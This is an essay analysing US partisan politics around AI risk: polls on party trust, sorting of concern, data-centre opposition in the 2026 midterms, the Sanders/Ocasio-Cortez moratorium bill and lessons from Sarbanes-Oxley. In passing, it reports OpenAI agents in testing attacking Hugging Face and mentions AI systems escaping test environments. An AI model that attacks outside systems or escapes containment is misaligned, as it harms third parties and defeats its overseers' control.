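Whether an AI risk campaign benefits from one party owning the issue depends on where it is trying to pass a law. In a state which that party controls, ownership would be a large advantage. In Washington, it could stop a bill from passing, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of senators.

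### How climate change became a Democratic issue

Climate change was not always a partisan issue in the United States. When the Republican George H. W. Bush ran for president in 1988, he promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that excused developing countries from cutting emissions, so Democrats were not united behind strict limits. In Gallup's polling that year, about half of each party's supporters thought the effects of global warming had already begun.

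By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans thought so, according to Gallup. Republican opinion had changed only slightly, while Democratic opinion had changed a lot. The parties then split even more sharply on priorities than on beliefs. In early 2020, nearly eight in ten Democrats and about one in five Republicans told Pew that climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress.

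Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula offer one explanation in *Party Cues in the News* (2021). News stories about the climate increasingly featured Democratic politicians, and Republican voters became more sceptical in response. On this account, a Democratic senator who speaks about the climate every week makes the issue more salient to everyone but more appealing only to her own supporters. This can't be the whole explanation, because coal and oil companies also had money to lose and found most of their allies in one party.

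Democratic ownership of the climate issue gave the climate movement a party that eventually delivered legislation. In 2009 a bill to cap emissions passed the House by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour, but never came to a vote in the Senate. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest climate law in American history without any Republican votes, using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. In 2025 Republicans ended or cut short many of its tax credits without any Democratic votes. The United States has also joined the Paris climate agreement under Democratic presidents and left it twice under Trump.

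Congress can use budget reconciliation to create tax credits, but Senate rules make it a poor way to regulate companies. Even if Democrats supported limits on AI as fully as they have supported action on climate change, they could not easily pass those limits the way they passed the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022.

### Which party voters trusted on AI

In December 2025 the Democratic-aligned polling project Navigator asked 1,000 registered voters which party they trusted more on AI. Republicans got 25% and Democrats 23%, while most respondents trusted neither or weren't sure (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025, *Views of AI and data centers*). An NBC News poll that ended on 3 March had similar results. In that poll, 20% of registered voters thought Republicans were better at dealing with AI, 19% thought Democrats were, 33% thought neither was good at it, and 24% saw no difference (Smith, 2026,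 *Poll*). Both parties scored lower on AI than on any other issue in the poll. Bill McInturff, a Republican pollster who worked on it, called the issue "up for grabs".

Later polls seem to contradict these and one another. In April, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* put the Democrats ahead by 51% to 46%. In September, a New York Times/Siena poll put the Republicans ahead by 42% to 40%. AI was the only issue on which they led, according to the Chinese-language World Journal's *紐時民調：選民對處理AI議題信任度 共和黨領先民主黨*. Democrats were 7 points ahead on both the economy and immigration, and 10 ahead on the deficit. A month later, a CNBC poll gave Democrats an 8-point lead on the expansion of data centres.

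| When | Subject of the question | Democrats | Republicans | Neither party | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AI | 23% | 25% | 52%, including unsure | Russell and colleagues |
| March 2026 | AI | 19% | 20% | 33%, plus 24% "about the same" | Smith |
| April 2026 | AI | 51% | 46% | none reported | Fox News |
| July 2026 | AI policies (which party people agree with) | 22% | 23% | 51% | Pew Research Center |
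| September 2026 | AI | 40% | 42% | none reported | World Journal |
| October 2026 | Expansion of data centres | 32% | 24% | 27% | UA.News |

The polls disagree much less if we leave out people who did not choose a party. Republicans then have 51% or 52% in four polls and 47% in Fox's, all close to even. The party totals differ because some pollsters let people say "neither" and others pushed them to choose.

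Navigator added "don't trust either party" to its questions in October 2025, and *Who Do Americans Trust* (Harty and Cousens, 2026) reports that trust in both parties then fell. On health care, it fell by 8 points for Democrats and 6 for Republicans. On the cost of living, it fell by 12 and 8. Some of this could be a real change of opinion between surveys, but the fact that both parties dropped at once on several issues suggests that the new option lowered their scores. A poll without that option makes both parties look more trusted than they are.

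TechRadar reports that the 42% to 40% question in the September poll was about data centres, while World Journal reports that it was about AI. World Journal is more likely to be right, since it presents the result as one of a series of questions on different issues. If TechRadar is right, Democrats went from 2 points behind on data centres to 8 ahead in about six weeks, which is possible in the middle of an advertising war but would be very fast.

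The overall gap was small, but preferences differed widely by age and sex. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailed by 32 among those under 30. Men preferred Republicans by 14 points, while women preferred Democrats by 6.

Of the six polls, only CNBC's shows a lead for either party that is too large to be explained by chance, and it asked about data centres. People may judge data centres by their effect on the environment or on electricity bills, and Democrats have long had an advantage on the environment. If voters come to see AI as a race with China, Republicans might benefit instead. In the October AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competing with countries like China as highly important, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

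By November, after two months of advertisements and alarming news, 43% of voters in the exit poll still trusted neither party on AI. None of these polls measured association, the other half of issue ownership. President Trump has promoted AI so loudly that voters may well link it with Republicans without trusting them to manage it. A pollster could check by asking people which party comes to mind when they hear about AI.

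### Concern is sorting by party

Worry about AI has begun to follow party lines, though it started out the other way round. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact* (2026) reports the results by party:

| Year | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited |
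|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% |

Liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans account for most of the change in concern about AI since 2023. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while it barely changed among moderates in both parties. Democrats have also overtaken Republicans in expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who expected this rose from 58% to 75% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 68% among Republicans.

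Opinions of the companies have diverged in a similar way. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of large companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By May 2026 the gap was 12 points (Axios 2026).

Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made the AI industry's growth a priority, so it would be natural for conservatives to worry less about AI and for liberals to grow more suspicious. Public opinion on climate polarized in the same period that politicians did. But the 7-point gap on AI in 2026 is much smaller than the gap of more than 30 points on global warming in 2008. The reversal within five years also suggests that views on AI are not yet deeply held, and another change of president could reverse them again.

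Support for regulating AI has split along party lines less than worry about AI has. In Navigator's December survey, 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation of AI. CNBC's question about a pause divided people more, and most of Trump's MAGA supporters preferred that development continue. A campaign for safety standards therefore faces less of a party divide than a campaign for a pause.

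### What the exit poll can't show

In the November exit poll, voters who called AI and data centres crucial to their vote backed Democrats by 66% to 31%. Almost any issue would have produced a similar split in 2026, though campaigners for AI rules have reason to quote this one.

Suppose 1,000 people vote, 520 for Democrats and 480 for Republicans, and all of them decided before hearing about a data centre. An interviewer then asks whether data centres were crucial. Democratic voters are angrier this year and more willing to call things crucial, so 30% of them (156 people) say yes, compared with 15% of Republican voters (72 people). The 228 people who called the issue crucial split 68% to 32% for Democrats, close to the real result, even though the issue changed nobody's vote.

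In Pew's October survey, Democratic voters rated more issues as very important than Republican voters did. The 20-point party gap on AI nearly disappears after adjusting for this, because AI made up roughly 6% of the Democratic side's "very important" answers and 5% of the Republican side's. In July, Pew found that Democrats were also more worried than Republicans about most economic problems, and that the gap on AI was smaller than the gaps on health costs, housing and unemployment.

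For comparison, 74% of voters called the war with Iran a crucial or major factor in the election, and 62% of them voted Democratic, according to a post quoted in HotAir's *What the Exit Polls Say About Why Republicans Lost* (2026). That 62% can't be ranked against the 66% for data centres, since the war group is much broader because it includes people who said "major". Still, the figures suggest that the Democratic lean among voters who cared about data centres was not unusual. Immigration enforcement was a partial exception, since CBS News found that it was more crucial to Republican voters.

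Democrats also had a very good year for reasons unrelated to AI. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, with voters unhappy about prices, tariffs and the war. Men split their votes about evenly, two years after Trump had won them by double digits. Yet just over half of voters had an unfavourable view of the Democratic Party. Petrocik would call this a lease, because Democrats gained votes from the president's party being in trouble on almost every issue.

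Most Republicans in the exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but CBS News reports that they mostly voted Republican anyway. Of the 23% of voters who called the issue crucial, 31% still backed a Republican, which is about 7% of all voters.

The best evidence that the issue helped Democrats comes from an August survey of 1,000 adults by the researchers who wrote for Talking Points Memo. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Much of that gap arises because Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be opposed (76% to 52%). But opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics.

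That result is suggestive, but voters' political preferences could have shaped their views on data centres, rather than the reverse. A lifelong Republican who had soured on Trump over petrol prices might vote Democratic and also turn against data centres because Trump praised them. She would still report the same party and ideology in a survey. Democratic candidates had also spent the summer attacking data centres, and voters often adopt the views of candidates they already like.

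The effect, if real, was probably small. If the 1% of voters who told the Republican firm Cygnal that AI drove their vote had voted on nothing else, and had split 66 to 31, Democrats would have gained about a third of a percentage point nationally. That could decide a very close race, but it can't explain the swing in South Carolina. The effect could have been larger in places with many proposed data centres.

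A better study would interview the same people in both elections and compare 2024 Trump voters whose county had since received a data-centre proposal with similar Trump voters whose county had not. If more of the first group had switched, and had not already been drifting away, the proposals would be a likely cause.

### Can Republicans compete?

Republicans began 2026 level with Democrats on AI, and in September it was their best issue relative to the other party. They also had voters to win, because the industry's position was unpopular even with Trump's base. In CNBC's October poll, 40% of MAGA supporters opposed a data centre within 10 miles of their home and 29% supported one. Among all Republicans and Republican-leaning people, support was 24%.

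Trump made this harder by arguing that the country had to stay ahead of China, attacking AI "doomers", and saying that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should go without data centres. As the election approached, he conceded that developers should compensate communities and supply their own electricity. The voluntary White House accord came in the same weeks. After the exit poll, the Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that "'beat China' did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to".

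As the election approached, many other Republican candidates broke with the president and distanced themselves from unrestricted construction. Byron Donalds in Florida and Doug Fiefia in Utah supported state AI rules and won. That stance didn't prevent them from winning, but because both states lean Republican, their wins don't show that it gained votes.

Democrats have not settled on a position either. Governor Hochul weakened New York's AI bill, and Governor Shapiro reversed his position on data centres. World Journal describes the party's views on AI as varied, with no common vision. Opposition to data centres united the party's candidates in 2026 but did not commit any of them to limits on the most advanced AI systems.

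That could change quickly now that Democrats are about to control Congress. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, wants the new majority to make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority, and Senator Ed Markey has promised many subpoenas. On Egan's account, a party comes to own an issue through hearings and bills. These would also produce a steady supply of news stories in which Democrats warn about AI, as happened with climate change after the 1990s.

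AI risk campaigns can't control which politicians take up their cause, but they can choose whom they recruit. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, lead the Public First super PAC network. Carson says politicians of both parties will have to take a critical stance on technology by 2028. The Republicans most worth recruiting may be conservatives who voiced worries about AI in 2023 but have since stopped, because they would be returning to an earlier view rather than adopting the other party's.

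## Can higher salience lead to worse policy?

Higher salience can lead to worse policy, especially when an issue needs precise rules and nobody has agreed on them before the public starts paying attention. Leicht makes this argument against campaigns to raise the salience of AI. He grants that public attention gives a policy more force, but doubts it will push policy in the direction the campaigns want.

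### How the public mood could take over

Most effects of AI reach people indirectly. A worker who loses her job in a slump can't tell whether AI or weak demand was responsible. Leicht expects that once AI job losses become a familiar subject, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever its cause. Benefits such as faster drug discovery are hard to trace to AI. The dangers that worry him most, including help with cyberattacks and systems that act unpredictably, may go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong. People could therefore care a lot about AI and still misunderstand its effects.

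Politicians add to the problem by trying to fit big new issues into what they already campaign on. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking corporate power, now wants to pause AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri who has long opposed the big technology companies, now criticises AI developers.

Congress's response to AI then depends on how strongly people connect AI with older grievances and how angry they are about those grievances. Congress might pass an AI bill in a recession that it wouldn't pass in a boom, even if the technology were equally dangerous both times. Public moods can also change fast, as the drug scare of 1989 showed.

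This kind of politics works well for blocking policies, such as the federal ban on state AI laws, because opponents don't have to agree on an alternative. It can also work for policies that need mass support but not fine detail, such as redistributing money to people who lose their jobs. Leicht thinks it works badly for treaties and for safety rules on the most advanced AI, where a clumsy version may be worse than nothing. For example, heavy-handed rules might lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use, where the public has less influence over them.

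He therefore wants specialists in industry and in the groups that favour regulation to settle the technical questions early. He even suggests that both sides use their political money to encourage politicians to talk about something else for a while. For issues that will become salient anyway, he recommends preparing proposals that fit what politicians will want to say. Someone who expects anger about job losses could start persuading populists now that a higher corporate income tax would be as popular as a special tax on AI use and would be better policy.

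### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

Leicht's main example is a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced on 25 March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to check that they are safe and don't threaten "the future of humanity"
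- AI does not displace workers
- AI companies share the wealth they generate with the public
- new data centres don't raise anyone's electricity bills
- they don't harm the environment or worsen climate change
- the communities affected can approve or reject them
- they receive no government subsidies
- they create union jobs

The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define, and any site above 20 megawatts with equipment that uses a great deal of power or is liquid-cooled. It would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI to countries without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, so the export ban would be nearly total at first.

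According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the bill aims to slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up", and the export ban would stop a global race to build dangerous AI. The announcement also says that more than 100 local communities had already passed moratoriums and 12 states were considering them. The bill cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

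The bill's moratorium would also give companies a strong reason to want a law. At present they gain from delay because they can keep building while Congress does nothing.

Most legislators in both parties rejected the proposed moratorium on AI data centers. Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator John Fetterman agreed with a warning that it would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China. An industry group predicted that it would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. Another Democratic senator, Mark Warner, called the moratorium "idiocy", according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026).

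Leicht calls the bill "an ineffective version of an ill-advised idea" and says that even people who might have supported it now defend it only as a way to send a message. He doesn't go through the bill's clauses, but they support some of his criticism. The approval rule applies only to products that a company releases, so it would not have covered the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were still in testing. Companies could also keep training models in their existing data centres.

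The conditions are also less demanding than they look. No law could guarantee that AI displaces no workers, but the moratorium would last only until Congress passed a law expressly ending it, which it could do at any time. In practice, the eight conditions would be a list of demands that Congress could choose not to meet. The sponsors could reasonably answer that the details belong in the later laws.

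The bill is good evidence that politicians fit AI into their existing message, since only one of its eight conditions concerns the safety of AI systems. It is weaker evidence that salience made the policy worse. AI had very low salience at the time by Gallup's measure, so Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez were hardly responding to widespread public demand. Leicht himself thinks their wing of the party would have turned against AI anyway, and that safety advocates only sped this up.

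### A law passed at peak attention

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a better test because the public was angry and Congress was in a hurry. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after investors learned of its accounting fraud, and the telecoms company WorldCom followed in summer 2002. By late July the American stock market had lost more than a third of its value in a year, and midterm elections were approaching. Congress passed the law almost unanimously. It created a board to inspect and discipline auditors, required most listed companies to pay their auditors to check the companies' safeguards against fraud, and set rules for corporate governance.

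Romano (2005) criticizes those last rules in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. She calls the Act "emergency legislation" from a "media frenzy", and argues that Congress ignored research showing that the rules wouldn't work. One rule allows only independent directors on the committee that oversees a company's audit. Romano collected 16 studies of such committees, and ten found that full independence brought no improvement. Five found an improvement, but she considers three of those unreliable.

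Congress also barely discussed the rules. Both houses had planned to make companies disclose loans to their executives, but a Senate amendment banned the loans instead, without any debate. One expert gave senators an article that cited an argument against relying on independent committees, and none of them discussed it. Business groups and accountants would normally have pointed out the rules' weaknesses, but the scandals had discredited them.

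According to Romano, several of the rules were old proposals that their supporters presented as responses to Enron, though they had little or nothing to do with why it failed. Kingdon's policy window favors proposals that are ready, whether or not they are good. Leicht's advice to prepare proposals early carries the same risk, as do AI risk campaigns' plans to have demands ready for the next incident. Romano proposes making the corporate rules optional and requiring periodic review of any law passed in a crisis.

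Later research is more favorable to the Act, but *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, found the evidence on the Act's net effect on society inconclusive. The thousand largest American companies spent an average of $5.9 million each on the checks of their safeguards in the first year, and small companies just big enough to need the checks paid 86% more in audit fees. Costs fell by 15 to 40% in the second year and by about another quarter after the rules changed in 2007.

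The benefits are harder to measure. Companies had to correct their published accounts more often at first, as auditors looked harder, and then much less often. The share of companies whose auditors reported weak safeguards fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. But the Act applied to nearly all large listed companies at once, so researchers had no similar exempt companies to compare them with. Investors might have forced companies to improve without a law after so many frauds.

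John Coates was more favourable when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2025 (Coates, 2025, *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*). He said that audit fees had stayed nearly flat after inflation from 2012 to 2021, and that the new board had clearly made audits more reliable. He was defending the board against proposals to end its work, and he had advised it and helped to oversee the Act's enforcement. He also chose figures that helped his case, citing a 2013 survey in which 80% of companies said the checks had improved their safeguards, but not its finding that only 30% thought the checks had raised investors' confidence in their own company.

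Romano and Coates disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly judge different parts of the Act. Her criticism does not cover the board, the part he praises most. Brown (2006) defended the Act against Romano's side of the debate in *Criticizing the Critics*, but also conceded that its craftsmanship was uneven.

The Act's design limited the damage from haste. Congress left the auditing standards to the board, which relaxed the most expensive requirements in 2007 after years of complaints. Coates and Srinivasan think the design worked as Congress intended. A follower of Culpepper might think business won back what it had lost once the public was paying less attention. Both readings fit the facts, but the checks survived for most listed companies, and it seems sensible to ask that a law written in a hurry include a board that can correct its own rules.

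Events before Enron count against Leicht's alternative. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, spent years trying to stop accounting firms from selling consulting to the companies they audited. Few voters were watching, opposition was strong, and in 2000 he settled for a partial ban. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress banned two services he had been unable to include. Romano would say the partial ban was the better policy. But oversight of auditors had also stayed weak, because the body responsible for it since 1978 had little authority and the audit firms dominated it. Specialists had more than 20 years to fix this without much public attention, but they did not.

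### Is a quiet compromise realistic?

Leicht anticipates the objection that companies won't compromise when the public isn't paying attention and will spend heavily to avoid regulation. The cuts to New York's RAISE Act support this objection. He replies that supporters of AI regulation, unlike small charities fighting tobacco companies, have money and contacts in Washington and can expect the public to join their side before long. Quiet bargaining helped produce the California and New York laws, though these mostly require disclosure.

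His reply works only if companies believe the public will get involved. Suppose a compromise would cost a company $10 million, and a law written by angry legislators would cost it $40 million. The company should compromise if it thinks the chance of that law is above one in four. If both sides' lobbyists keep the subject out of the news and the chance falls to one in ten, the company should refuse, because refusing costs it only $4 million on average. Quiet negotiators therefore need someone else to keep the threat of public involvement credible. Leicht wants to use populism as a threat too, so his disagreement with the campaigns is partly about how much public attention is needed.

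Others object that deals without legal force don't constrain companies. When Trump invited technology companies to the White House in March 2026 to commit to generating their own power, he said they needed "some PR help". Sanders answered that voters needed far more than "voluntary assurances". The history of auditing supports him, since self-regulation in that industry ended in a string of frauds. But this objection only partly applies to Leicht, who wants legislation that both sides can accept.

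Asking the public to wait is harder to defend, and Leicht says the question keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives may try to work out a solution first, at least until the next presidential election, and that voters can then judge the result. Legislators settle many technical matters this way. But voters can judge a record only if they hear about it, and some decisions about advanced AI may be hard to reverse by then. Leicht also suggests that both lobbies pay to keep the subject out of politics, which goes further than leaving legislators alone to work. It would let AI companies and their investors, who fund much of that spending, help decide when the public gets a say.

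### Who should accept the gamble?

Leicht describes raising salience as a bet that makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. He accepts that people who think catastrophe is likely will take any progress they can get, even if it is unreliable. They might be right to do so.

Suppose a loud campaign has a 10% chance of winning a law that halves the risk of catastrophe, and a 30% chance of producing an expensive law that does nothing about it. A quiet effort has a 60% chance of winning a modest law that cuts the risk by a twentieth. Someone who puts the risk at 50% expects the loud campaign to remove 2.5 percentage points of risk and the quiet effort 1.5. For them, the extra point is probably worth the chance of an expensive law that does nothing. Someone who puts the risk at 1% expects reductions of only 0.05 and 0.03 points, and has much less reason to take that chance.

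The pessimist should change her mind if the bad law would raise the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, from 50% to 55%. The loud campaign would then cut the risk by only 1 percentage point on average, and the quiet effort would be better. A bad law could raise the risk if, as Leicht fears, it pushed the most powerful systems out of public view, or if it turned one party against all AI rules. The case for a loud campaign therefore depends on how likely catastrophe is and on whether bad laws would raise that risk or only waste money, and nobody has good evidence on either question.

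### Do data centres crowd out other rules?

Leicht put the chance of the Sanders bill's policies succeeding at "basically nil". A moratorium has since gained prominent supporters in both parties, though Trump could still veto it. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. After the midterms, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to back a moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Days later, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national one, as Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports.

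This attention could help people who want limits on the most advanced AI. Training large models takes a lot of computing power, so a data centre moratorium might slow their development even if legislators passed it to keep electricity bills low. A popular bill about data centres can also carry a safety rule that would not pass alone, as the Sanders bill tries to do. The effect on computing power would be smaller if companies built elsewhere. The Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia, and says such moves may take investment away from American communities.

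But Congress could also satisfy most opponents of data centres without regulating the AI systems inside them. A bill that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026 would make data centres supply their own power and disclose how much they use. The bill addresses a common complaint but would do nothing about an AI system that escapes its test environment. Voters who don't follow AI policy closely might then see less need for other rules.

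The parties also have their own reasons to focus on data centres. Cohen (2026), in *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers*, argues that opposing them can broaden the Democrats' appeal by uniting rural and urban communities. Testing standards for AI models offer the party no similar benefit. Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, cites a Newsweek analysis that found the strongest supporters of faster construction were the most likely to lose their seats. Some of them probably lost because they were Republicans in a bad year, but their colleagues may still take the losses as a warning about data centres.

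The House version shows one small sign of displacement. Sanders's office had said that his bill would protect "the future of humanity". The corresponding line in the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) refers instead to "long-term economic and social stability". The same announcement quotes her on the "existential harm" from AI, so the change may just be an editor's choice.

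The next Congress could provide better evidence. If committees take up a moratorium and the clause requiring federal approval of AI products survives, attention to data centres will have helped. It probably won't have if Congress drops that clause and passes a bill about electricity.

Researchers could also compare legislators whose districts received a data-centre proposal with similar legislators whose districts did not. Developers choose sites mainly for land and power, so the two groups should have held similar views on AI beforehand. If the first group went on to sponsor more bills on advanced AI, attention to data centres would seem to be spreading to advanced AI, and if they sponsored fewer, it would seem to be crowding those bills out. State legislatures would provide plenty of cases, since the Cato Institute counts more than 1,000 AI bills in their last two sessions.

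A survey experiment would be cheaper. Pollsters could tell a random half of respondents that Congress had just made data centres pay for their own electricity, then ask everyone how much priority the government should give to safety standards for advanced AI. If the informed half gave the standards lower priority than the other half did, campaigns would have reason to worry about winning on data centres first.
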